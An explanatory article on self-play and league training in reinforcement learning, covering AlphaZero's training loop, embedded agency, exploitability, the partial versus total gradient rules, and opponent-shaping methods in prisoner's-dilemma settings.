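# Self-play and league training: learning in an environment that contains copies of the learner

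## Agents, environments and the boundary between them

Self-play trains a computer program to make decisions by having it play against itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. A broader definition in *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), a paper on training language models to detect false statements, also includes "co-evolving counterparts", meaning other learners that improve alongside the agent. League training is a large-scale variant in which several learners with different objectives train at the same time and draw their opponents from a shared, growing pool. The appeal is largely practical, since a program that supplies its own opponents needs no library of expert games and faces stronger opponents as it improves.

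Self-play dates to the 1950s, when Arthur Samuel's checkers program at IBM improved partly by playing one version of itself against another. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon added a neural network, which started from random weights, chose the moves for both sides of a backgammon game and learned from the results. Tesauro (1995) reported in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that a later version lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. In October 2017 the AI lab DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) reported in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* that it won 100–0 against the earlier AlphaGo that had defeated a human champion. AlphaZero followed two months later and learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with one architecture. *Learning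 to Play* (2026) credits it as the first program to be both general and strong. In chess it examined about 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for its opponent Stockfish, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). In 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at the team video game Dota 2, and DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II. From 2024 on, researchers applied self-play to language models. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model both to write training environments, as executable programs, and to solve them. At 30 billion parameters, the model scored 5.3 points higher, averaged over eight benchmarks, than the best model trained on a fixed set of environments.

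### The reinforcement learning loop

Reinforcement learning is a framework for programs that learn by trial and error. It divides the world into an agent and an environment, which interact in steps. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the position on a backgammon board, and its policy turns the observation into an action. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, whose weights (adjustable numbers) determine the probability of each action. The environment responds by moving to a new state and returning a new observation and a reward, a number that measures how well things went. An episode is one run of this exchange from start to finish, such as a game of backgammon or a conversation with a chatbot.

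The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole episode, not just at the next step. Formally, it maximises the expected value of the return

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, as Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works out, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. A discounted agent therefore has a reason to hurry.

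An agent usually acts many times between updates to its weights. Each update makes actions that led to high returns more probable, then the agent generates new data with the new weights and the cycle repeats. Learning is hard because rewards are often sparse and late. A backgammon game between competent players takes 50 or 60 moves and yields one result, from which the algorithm must determine which moves to credit. Tesauro calls this the temporal credit assignment problem.

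It helps to write down the probability of an episode. If s stands for states and a for actions, and the agent sees the full state, that probability is

p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

The factors marked π are the agent's policy, which training changes. The factors marked p belong to the environment. The agent may know nothing about them at the start, but in the standard setting they stay the same throughout training. Every policy therefore has a definite expected return, so any two policies can be compared, and the algorithm can make progress towards a fixed target, the best policy.

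### Alexei and Emmy

The Cartesian boundary is the assumed line between agent and environment. Only actions cross it in one direction, and only observations and rewards in the other. It is named after Descartes, who held that mind and matter are different substances. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes single-agent reinforcement learning as typically assuming a clean separation of this kind. The purest example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" because it acts on its environment from outside, and nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy.

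*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain why the boundary between agent and environment matters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game.

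Emmy is playing real life, and she is inside the world she is trying to influence. Demski and Garrabrant list four ways in which an embedded agent like her differs from Alexei, each of which brings its own trouble:

- She has no well-defined input and output channels. Which action she takes is just another fact about the world, so nobody hands her a function from possible actions to results.
- She is smaller than her environment. Textbook Bayesian reasoning begins with a complete list of possible worlds and strikes out those that the evidence contradicts, but Emmy cannot store even one of these worlds in full detail.
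- She can reason about herself and improve herself. She then needs some assurance that a change is an improvement, and that her goals will survive it.
- She consists of the same sort of parts as everything around her. Some of those parts may come to pursue aims of their own, for example when a search for good plans turns up a subsystem that does its own optimising.

The two authors derive four research problems from these. Decision theory concerns how an agent should choose when it is part of the world. Embedded world-models concern how an agent can represent a world too large to fit inside it. Robust delegation concerns handing a task to a more capable successor, including the agent's own future self. Subsystem alignment concerns keeping an agent's parts from working against the whole.

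An agent that reasons about its own choices can go wrong even in a simple case. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it decides by searching for proofs about what each action would bring. Without making a formal error, it can prove "if I take the ten, I get nothing" and so take the five. The statement is true because the agent doesn't take the ten, and in logic a conditional with a false premise is true.

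Reinforcement learners have a rough remedy: they act at random now and then and see what happens. Demski and Garrabrant think this helps in many cases, but not all. Suppose an applicant for a job as a security guard faces an interviewer who can read the applicant's source code. A single random theft might go unpredicted and unpunished, but the interviewer would turn down an applicant with a settled policy of stealing. Trying an action once can have different consequences from having a policy of taking it regularly whenever something else in the environment responds to the policy itself.

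An environment much larger than the agent may contain several copies of it, and Demski and Garrabrant argue that the agent then no longer has clearly defined input and output channels. If two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, they will make the same decisions. Whether the agent controls one body or two then depends on where we draw the boundary around it.

### Best responses, equilibria and exploitability

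Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example of the same difficulty. If both players want to win and each can predict the other better than chance, the result is something like the liar paradox ("this sentence is not true"), because a player whose move has been correctly predicted has a reason not to make it. Game theory avoids the problem by letting players randomise, and its terms are the standard ones for describing the goal of self-play.

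Rock-paper-scissors is a two-player zero-sum game, so whatever one player wins, the other loses. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A best response is a policy that earns the highest expected payoff against a given opponent's policy. The best response to "always rock" is "always paper". A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only their own policy. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may randomise. For two-player zero-sum games, John von Neumann had shown in 1928 that there is a single number, the value of the game, such that one player can guarantee winning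 at least that much on average and the other can guarantee losing no more than that on average. In rock-paper-scissors the players' positions are identical, so the value is 0.

Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of this guarantee. It is the amount that a best-responding opponent wins against the policy, over and above the value of the game. Murphy gives a version for a pair of policies, π₁ and π₂, that averages over the two players:

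exploitability = ½ [ max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′) ]

Here J is the expected payoff to player 1. The maximum and minimum are over all policies π₁′ and π₂′ that players 1 and 2, respectively, could switch to. If both players always choose rock, player 1 could switch to paper and earn +1, and player 2 could do the same and reduce player 1's payoff to −1. The exploitability is ½ [1 − (−1)] = 1, the worst possible score in this game. If both players choose each move with probability 1/3, a player who switches to any other policy still wins, draws and loses equally often, so both terms are 0 and the exploitability is 0.

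Suppose a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. On average, an opponent who answers with rock earns s − p, one who answers with paper earns r − s, and one who answers with scissors earns p − r. The player's exploitability is the largest of these three numbers. For example, if the player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always picks paper earns 1/4 per game on average. Since the three numbers add up to zero, the largest can be zero only if all of them are, which means r = p = s. The uniform mixture is therefore the only policy that nobody can exploit, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to use it.

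A policy can win often and still be highly exploitable. Against players who always choose scissors, "always rock" wins every game, yet it is as exploitable as a policy can be. The uniform mixture breaks even on average against every opponent, including one who always plays rock. In large games such as Go, nobody can compute exploitability exactly, because finding a best response is itself a hard problem. Researchers instead use ordinary reinforcement learning to train a new opponent against the fixed policy. The opponent's average winnings beyond the value of the game are a lower bound on the policy's exploitability, since a better opponent might win more.

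All of this works best when the game is zero-sum. When players share some interests, an equilibrium can be bad for all of them. In Zhang and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners serve seven years each if both confess and two years each if both deny. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to confess.

### An environment with the learner in it

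Self-play fits a game for two into a loop built for one by counting the opponent as part of the environment. In a symmetric game such as chess the same policy can play both sides, if it sees the board from the appropriate side each time. Murphy writes the environment that one player then faces as

p^π(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | ψ(s)) × p(s′ | s, a, b)

where a is the player's own move, b is the opponent's reply, ψ(s) is the position as the opponent sees it, and the sum runs over all possible replies. The rules of the game, p(s′ | s, a, b), are as fixed as ever. But the learner's own policy π now stands on the right-hand side, inside the function that is supposed to describe the world outside the learner.

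Standard learning algorithms run on this environment without modification, as systems from TD-Gammon to AlphaZero show. But each update to the weights changes the environment as well as the player, so the best policy against the current opponent may not be the best against the next one. The learner still resembles Alexei in that it sends out moves and receives positions and results, and its network does not change partway through a move. It also resembles Emmy, because its environment contains something that decides exactly as it does, or as it once did if the opponent is a stored older version. Which comparison fits better, and what goes wrong in training when the algorithm treats the learner as Alexei regardless?

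## How a copy of the learner enters training

In AlphaZero, a copy of the learner's network plays the other side of every training game. The same network also predicts the opponent's replies whenever the program looks ahead.

### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero has one neural network, which takes a board position s, seen from the side of the player to move, and produces two outputs:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

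Here θ stands for the network's weights, p is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and v is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is. Versions of AlphaGo before AlphaGo Zero used two separate networks, a policy network for the moves and a value network for the result (DeepMind, 2017). The weights θ start out random, and training repeats four steps.

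1. **Search.** The program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, a form of look-ahead that builds a tree of possible continuations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position that is new to the tree. The network evaluates the new position once, and the search averages the result into its estimates for all the moves that led there. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for every move of its training games.
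2. **Play.** The search turns the number of times it tried each move into a probability, π_search(a), and the program draws its move from these probabilities. Then it is the other side's turn, and the same program searches again with the same weights.
3. **Store.** At the end of the game the rules give a result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Every position in the game becomes a training example, made up of the position, the search probabilities and the result for the player who was to move.
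4. **Update.** Gradient descent, a method that changes the weights in small steps, reduces the loss (z − v)² − Σ_a π_search(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖². The squared term pulls v towards the actual result, the sum pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the last term keeps the weights small. The new weights play the next games.

The loop works because the network plays much better with search than without it. Silver and colleagues measured this for AlphaGo Zero on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. The network rated 3,055 when it simply played its most probable move and 5,185 when it used search. Each update therefore trains the network to imitate a much stronger player, which is the same network using search.

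AlphaZero trained on chess for nine hours, over 44 million games and 700,000 network updates. It used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to play the games and 64 to train the network. Researchers still build on this loop. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes the inefficiency of starting every game from an empty board, and a 2023 method called Go-Exploit that starts games from stored positions instead. Go-Exploit still has the learner play against itself, but it learned Connect Four and small-board Go from fewer samples than AlphaZero.

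AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, tested each new network before letting it play training games. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best network so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. This threshold makes it unlikely that a network passes by luck. If the games are independent, a network of exactly equal strength wins 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so it passes about one time in fifty. Until a new network passed, the best network so far kept playing both sides of the training games, in batches of 25,000, so the network in training learned from games it had not played.

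AlphaGo Zero tested each new network against the current best before using it for self-play. AlphaZero has no such test and always plays with its latest weights. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* reports that AlphaZero still won 60 games to 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. The two programs differ in other ways too, so the match shows that a strong program can do without the test, but not whether the test helped or hurt. The test was also narrow, since a network could beat the current best and still lose to an older version it was not tested against.

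### The opponent inside the search

At each position in the tree, the search follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average value of the move so far, N is the number of times the search has tried it, P is the probability the network gives it, and c is a constant. The second part is a bonus for moves with high P and low N. On the opponent's turns, the search uses the same formula and the same network, with the board turned round. Murphy describes this as modelling the opponent with one's own policy, with the roles reversed, and Silver and colleagues call the search a self-play algorithm.

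In a training game, this model of the opponent uses the same weights as the real opponent, but it matches the opponent's strength less exactly. The real opponent runs a full search before each move, while the modeled opponent gets only the simulations that reach its position.

If the opponent is not a copy of the learner, the weights may be wrong too. Suppose the network gives one of the opponent's replies a probability of 0.6 and another a probability of 0.001, and both have an average value of zero because the position looks even. By the formula, the search tries the second reply only after it has tried the first about 600 times. With 800 simulations for the whole tree, it may never try the second reply. An opponent with different habits might play that reply at once, but a copy of the learner probably would not, because it starts from the same probability of 0.001. During training, AlphaGo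 Zero and AlphaZero add random noise to the probabilities at the start of each search so that such moves can be discovered.

More search reduces this error but amounts to assuming that the opponent is perfectly rational. Hernandez, Baier and Kaisers (2022) point out in *BRExIt* that with unlimited simulations, the measured values override the network's probabilities, and the search approaches a best response to such an opponent. This is safe, but it is not the best response to an opponent with known weaknesses. BRExIt instead uses the opponent's actual policy, or a learned model of it, for the probabilities on the opponent's turns. In Connect Four, it learned better policies against fixed test opponents than the standard method did. They deliberately let the search overrule the opponent model, because a player that relies on the model completely becomes brittle, especially if the model is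 imperfect.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) faced the same problem when they trained a player to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program trained by AlphaZero-style self-play. Their player's own network would have been a poor guide to KataGo's moves, so the search used KataGo's network on KataGo's turns. One version drew moves straight from that network, as if KataGo did not search. A second version, which took more compute, ran KataGo's full search at every one of its turns in the tree. An opponent's network alone can be a poor model of its moves if the opponent also searches. Against KataGo searching eight positions per move, one of the trained players won 15% of games with the first version and 88% with the second.

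### An opponent as an objective

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* gives a compact notation for what happens when an opponent becomes part of the environment. In it, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) write a whole game as a function of two agents:

φ : W × W → ℝ, with φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v)

W is the set of possible agents, for example all settings of a network's weights, and v and w are now two agents in W. φ(v, w) is positive if v beats w, negative if v loses, and zero if they tie. One definition of φ(v, w) is the probability that v beats w, minus ½. If v wins 70% of the games, φ(v, w) is 0.2 and φ(w, v) is −0.2. φ is called antisymmetric because it changes sign when its two inputs are swapped.

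The function φ takes weights as inputs, so it depends on the architecture that turns weights into moves as well as on the rules of the game. Changing the architecture changes φ, even if the rules of chess stay the same.

Reinforcement learning needs a function of one agent, a score for the learner to raise. Balduzzi and colleagues get one with an operation that mathematicians call currying. It takes a function of two inputs, holds one of them fixed and returns a function of the other:

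w ↦ φ_w(•) = φ(•, w)

The dot marks where the learner goes. Fixing opponent w defines an objective, φ_w, which gives every possible learner a score. In rock-paper-scissors, fixing the opponent at "always rock" gives the scores 0 for rock, +1 for paper and −1 for scissors, which is the first column of the payoff table. Fixing it at "always paper" gives the second column, where scissors scores highest. The rules are the same in both cases, but the learner's environment and best policy differ.

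Training then needs what Balduzzi and colleagues call an oracle, any procedure that takes an agent and an objective and returns an agent with a higher score, if it can find one. Reinforcement learning can play this part. Training against a fixed opponent w and training by self-play differ only in the subscript:

- Fixed opponent: vₜ₊₁ = oracle(vₜ, φ_w)
- Self-play: vₜ₊₁ = oracle(vₜ, φ_vₜ)

In self-play, each new agent becomes the opponent that defines the objective for the next round, whereas with a fixed opponent w the objective never changes. Within each round, however, the oracle treats the opponent in the objective's subscript as a constant, just as it would treat w.

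When skill decides most games, self-play has the advantage of matching the learner with an opponent of equal strength. In the Elo model, the probability of winning is an S-shaped function of the difference between two ratings, and the curve is steepest where the ratings are equal. If the learner already beats its opponent 99% of the time, the slope is about one twenty-fifth of that maximum, so further improvement hardly changes the score and the learner gets almost no signal. But in self-play, a gain against the latest version guarantees a gain against earlier ones only if the game is transitive, which rock-paper-scissors is not.

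Antisymmetry also means that any agent v scores zero against itself, since φ(v, v) = −φ(v, v) implies φ(v, v) = 0. A beginner and a world champion would get the same score this way, so researchers have to measure progress in self-play against other opponents.

### Four ways to supply the opponent

The opponent w can be the learner's current network, a delayed snapshot of it, a network drawn from a pool, or another network that is learning at the same time. The table covers the case where the weights stay fixed throughout each game.

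| Opponent | Fixed within an episode | Changes between updates | Whose moves train the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current network, as in AlphaZero | One set of weights, used by both sides | Both sides change together and stay identical | Both sides' |
| Delayed snapshot | The learner's weights and the older copy's | The learner changes; the copy changes only when a newer one replaces it | Usually the learner's alone |
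| Draw from a pool | The learner's weights and those of the opponent drawn | The learner changes, and so may the pool's members and the odds of meeting each | Usually the learner's alone |
| Concurrent learner | The current weights of two separate networks | Both networks change, each through its own updates | Each network learns from its own side |

A program that trains on both sides of a game gets about twice as many examples from it. This works when both sides have the same weights, because every move is then the learner's own. When the opponent is a different program, training on its moves can teach the learner to imitate it. Wang and colleagues used only the positions in which their own player was to move, because they wanted it to exploit KataGo rather than mimic it. The opponent's moves can still be used for a separate prediction task. KataGo learns to predict the opponent's next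 move, which speeds up training, although it does not use the prediction when it chooses a move.

AlphaGo Zero is an exception to the table's second row. Its delayed snapshot plays both sides, and the network in training learns from all the moves. The network is trained to imitate the snapshot's play because the snapshot's search usually finds better moves than the network would on its own.

Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, describe the first three arrangements as settings of one procedure. Before each episode, a sampling rule picks opponents from a pool, which they call a menagerie. After the episode, the learner updates its policy, and a gating function determines whether to add the new version to the pool and whether to discard old ones. If the sampling rule always picks the current policy, they call the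 procedure naive self-play. OpenAI Five mixed two arrangements, playing 80% of its training games by naive self-play and 20% against past versions of itself.

Their procedure trains only one policy, and every member of the pool must descend from it, so it leaves out concurrent learners. Zhang and colleagues' broader framework includes them. It distinguishes standard training, which trains one new policy at a time and then adds it to the population, from ongoing training, in which members of the population keep learning. A league combines concurrent learners with a pool of snapshots. In *TStarBot-X*, a project to train a StarCraft II player, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) had each learner store a copy of itself in the league about every 12 hours. The main experiment ran for 57 days, long enough for a learner that trained throughout to store more than a hundred copies.

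### Fixed during a game, drifting over the run

Within one game, the opponent can count as part of the environment. If the opponent's weights stay the same, its replies to any given position have fixed probabilities, and so do the positions that the learner sees next. Each frozen opponent therefore creates its own Markov decision process, an environment whose transition probabilities and rewards follow fixed rules.

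The environment may change from one game to the next. An environment whose rules change over time is non-stationary, and most guarantees that reinforcement learning will converge assume a stationary one. In naive self-play, the environment changes with every update. With a snapshot, it stays the same for a while and then changes abruptly. With a concurrent learner, it changes even if the first learner stops learning.

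Adding snapshots to a pool changes the learner's mix of opponents, even if the existing snapshots stay the same. If the system draws opponents uniformly from ten snapshots, the learner meets each in a tenth of its games. After ten more join, it meets each in a twentieth. The number of possible environments also grows quickly in games with more players. For example, ten snapshots can fill three other seats in 1,000 ways. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a self-play system could give the learner a label for the current combination of players, which would turn the problem into learning several known tasks.

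The opponent may change even during a game. AlphaZero's chess run averaged more than 20 updates a second. At 40 milliseconds a move, a game of 100 total moves lasts four seconds, during which the optimiser makes more than 80 updates. The environment is strictly fixed only if the players use none of these updates until the game ends.

Drift also makes old data less accurate. The value v should predict the result between two players of the current strength and style, but the stored results come from earlier players. AlphaGo Zero drew its training examples from the last 500,000 games, about a tenth of the 4.9 million in its three-day run. A longer record gives the network more varied and steadier data, but more of that data comes from outdated players.

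Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero learned Go smoothly, without the oscillations or sudden forgetting that earlier research had led them to expect. But their learning curve is based on games between successive versions of the program, which may not measure strength reliably. When they compared AlphaGo Zero with other programs, they included the results of earlier AlphaGo matches against human professionals, because ratings from self-play alone would have been unrealistically high.

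In self-play, the learner's own updates cause its environment to drift. Many other learners also face drifting environments, but the drift can happen regardless of what they learn. For example, a delivery robot that trains from summer into winter has to cope with ice, which would come whatever the robot learned.

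## What the learning rule ignores about its own copies

A self-play learner changes its own environment with every update, but the learning rule computes each update as if the opponent were fixed. It therefore leaves out the effect that changing the weights has on the opponent.

### Two derivatives

Let u(θ, θ′) be the payoff that a player with weights θ gets against a copy with weights θ′. In ordinary self-play the two are equal, but θ still matters in two places, through the learner's own moves and through the copy's replies. If a small change reaches both places, the payoff changes at the rate

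d/dθ u(θ, θ) = ∂₁u(θ, θ) + ∂₂u(θ, θ)

Here ∂₁ and ∂₂ are the derivatives in the first and second arguments, each taken with the other argument held fixed. Ordinary self-play uses only ∂₁. It computes how the payoff would change if only the learner changed, takes a step in that direction, and then gives the copy the new weights. *Solving Infinite-Player Games with Player-to-Strategy Networks* (2025) defines the update for players who share one network in the same way, differentiating with respect to the deviating player's strategy and only then setting that strategy equal to the shared one. We call this the partial rule. The alternative, the total rule, uses the sum of both derivatives, so its objective is u(θ, θ).

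Policy-gradient methods make a move more probable in proportion to the return that followed it. The partial rule weights each side's moves by that side's own return, which is how *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (2020) describes training a network that several players share. The total rule weights both sides' moves by the learner's return. If the copy made a move that helped the learner, that move becomes more probable, even if it made the copy lose the game.

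### One step in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose that two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 5, and the cooperator gets 0. If the learner cooperates with probability p and its copy with probability q, the learner's expected payoff is

u(p, q) = 3pq + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 4q − pq

The derivative in p is −1 − q, which is negative whatever the copy does. The partial rule therefore lowers p to 0, where both players defect and earn 1 each.

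The partial rule leaves out the derivative in q, which is 4 − p and always positive. Setting q = p gives u(p, p) = 1 + 3p − p², with slope 3 − 2p. This is positive from p = 0 to p = 1, so the total rule ends in full cooperation and a payoff of 3. A player who takes its own choice as evidence of what an identical twin will do reaches the same answer.

A single update shows how the partial rule goes wrong. When both players cooperate with probability p = 0.5, each earns 2.25. An update with step size 0.1 lowers p to 0.35, which raises the learner's payoff to 2.475 against the old copy. But the next opponent also cooperates with probability 0.35, and the payoff drops to about 1.93. With the same starting point and step size, the total rule raises p to 0.7, and each player earns 2.61.

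Which rule is better depends on which opponents the trained policy will face. If the opponent had stayed at 0.5, the total rule's step would have lowered the payoff from 2.25 to 1.95. A policy that always cooperates earns nothing against a defector. In the terms of performative prediction, a theory of learners that shape their own data, mutual defection is performatively stable here and mutual cooperation is performatively optimal.

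### Three kinds of symmetric game

In a symmetric game, the missing term also measures how the learner's policy affects the copy's payoff. That payoff is u(θ′, θ), with the copy's own weights first, so it changes with the learner's weights θ at the rate ∂₂u(θ′, θ), which equals the missing term when the players are identical. Ordinary self-play therefore ignores this effect, and the total rule amounts to maximising the two payoffs together. Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) prove in *Best Response Shaping* that the total rule is equivalent to self-play with shared rewards.

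| Payoffs | Missing term ∂₂u(θ, θ) | Total rule |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | −∂₁u(θ, θ) | Always zero |
| Common to both players | ∂₁u(θ, θ) | Same direction as the partial rule, twice the size |
| Mixed motives | Depends on the game | Can agree or conflict with the partial rule |

In a zero-sum game the two terms cancel, since every policy scores zero against itself. A chess program trained by the total rule would therefore learn nothing, and self-play works in zero-sum games because the learning rule ignores half of the derivative. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves that the same cancellation can occur when a language model is trained with GRPO, a method that scores a group of answers and reinforces those that beat the group's average. If one answer plays both sides of a zero-sum game, it earns r in one role and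 −r in the other. The group's average is then zero, and the two updates to the answer's probability cancel exactly in every batch. This happens only if the same answer fills both roles within one group, and using separate copies of the model avoids it.

When both players receive the same payoff, the rules agree. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) proves the stronger result that if no small change to the policy all players share would improve the team's payoff, then no single player can improve it by switching to another policy, however different. In the paper's example, two identical taxis can each drive people home or to work, and the team earns 2 if they split up and 1 if they go the same way. If each taxi goes to work with probability p, the team earns 1 + 2p − 2p² on average. This average is highest at p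 = 1/2, where the team earns 1.5, and neither taxi can raise it by changing its policy alone.

Two taxis with different policies could earn 2, so sharing a policy lowers what they can earn even when the rules agree. An equilibrium can also be a bad shared policy. If the team earns 1 when the taxis go the same way and 0 when they split up, it is still an equilibrium for each taxi to toss a coin, but this earns 0.5 on average, less than any other shared policy.

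In mixed-motive games, the missing term can be positive or negative. In the prisoner's dilemma at p = 0.5, it is +3.5, while the term that the partial rule keeps is −1.5.

### The repeated dilemma

If the players meet repeatedly and remember earlier moves, they can reward cooperation and punish defection. The best-known strategy for this is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Mutual cooperation can then be an equilibrium, so the partial rule might reach it.

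Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, found that self-play usually does not lead to cooperation in social dilemmas. They gave the players a memory of one round and started each game as if both had just cooperated. Self-play reliably led to cooperation only when the payoffs made cooperating the better choice even in a single round, so the game was no longer a dilemma. They suggest that constant defection is a simpler equilibrium, and that learning reaches it from more starting points.

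Lerer and Peysakhovich also compared selfish training with training on the sum of both players' rewards, using a game called Coins. Two players move around a small board and earn a point for any coin they pick up, but a player loses two points whenever the other takes a coin of that player's colour. Selfish learners took every coin, while those trained on the summed reward cooperated by taking only coins of their own colour. In matches between the finished policies, two cooperators earned 68 points each and two selfish players earned 2 each. When a cooperator met a selfish player, the cooperator lost 56 points and the selfish player earned 109. Their solution was an agent that keeps both policies and switches to the selfish one for a while if its partner gains too much by deviating from cooperation. This agent earned 63 points against itself and lost only 14 against a selfish player.

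### Shaping an opponent that learns

The total rule assumes that the opponent changes exactly as the learner does. Opponent-shaping methods assume instead that the opponent is a separate learner, which updates its weights to raise its own payoff, and that the learner can influence those updates. The first was LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. A LOLA agent maximises

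V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² = η ∂V²/∂θ²

V¹ and V² are the expected returns of the learner and its opponent. Δθ² is the step the opponent would take next under the partial rule, with step size η. The learner's update adds one term to the ordinary gradient. This term is the effect of the learner's policy on the opponent's next step, multiplied by the effect of that step on the learner's return.

In the one-shot dilemma above, this would push the learner further towards defection. The opponent's own derivative is −1 − p, so the more the learner cooperates, the faster the opponent moves towards defection. LOLA's extra term is therefore −η(4 − p), which is negative. Shaping can help in the repeated game because a policy there can reward the opponent for cooperating.

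Foerster and colleagues tested this with payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 training runs, pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98 per round and pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 20.8% for ordinary learners. In a version of the game Coins, ordinary learners picked up coins of either colour indiscriminately, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour. This share fell to about 60% when the LOLA agents had to estimate the opponent's weights from its moves instead of reading them directly.

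LOLA assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner, which is false when the other agent also uses LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the method inconsistent for this reason. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) shows that LOLA's extra term can also push agents away from a point where neither has any reason to change its policy.

Another weakness is that such methods look only a few updates ahead. Aghajohari and colleagues showed that an opponent could exploit agents trained by POLA, a successor to LOLA, by searching for a best response to the finished policy. They instead trained an agent against a network that approximates a best response to the agent's current policy, and added the total rule as a training term. In a six-round dilemma, this agent learned tit-for-tat. Without the added term, it learned to defect first and then copy the opponent, so two such agents would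 defect against each other for the whole game. Agents trained with the total rule alone are easy to exploit, but here the rule gave agents that could already retaliate a reason to cooperate with copies of themselves.

### Cooperation from a mixed pool

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, obtained cooperation without shared rewards or shaping terms. Their agents play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma and see the full history of the game. In each round, both players get 1 if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

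Each learner plays half its training games against another learner, which has its own weights, and half against a random "tabular" policy. A tabular policy is a list of five cooperation probabilities, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Learners get no label identifying the opponent, so they have to infer what it is from its moves.

Weis and colleagues tried A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method, and their own algorithm, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), which trains a model to predict how the game will continue and uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead when choosing a move. With both algorithms, the learners came to cooperate with each other.

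Either of two changes to the design led to mutual defection instead:

- **No tabular opponents.** Each learner trained only against another learner. For PPI, this run also replaced the games used for pretraining, so the missing opponents were not the only difference.
- **Labelled opponents.** The mixed pool stayed, but the learner received the opponent's five probabilities at the start of the game, or a signal that the opponent was another learner.

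The proposed explanation involves extortion, a way of playing that makes it worthwhile for the opponent to cooperate but keeps the larger share of the gains. Weis and colleagues tested it in stages:

1. They trained an agent only against tabular policies. It learned to identify its opponent during the game and move towards a best response, without any change to its weights.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, whose habit of adapting made it possible to steer.
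3. They trained two extorting agents against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within the game, and the weight updates then reinforced the change.

The evidence for the third stage is weaker with A2C. The A2C agents also moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later went back to defecting, depending on the random seed. In the second stage, the A2C exploiter seemed to have found a complicated trick against its particular victim rather than a regular form of extortion.

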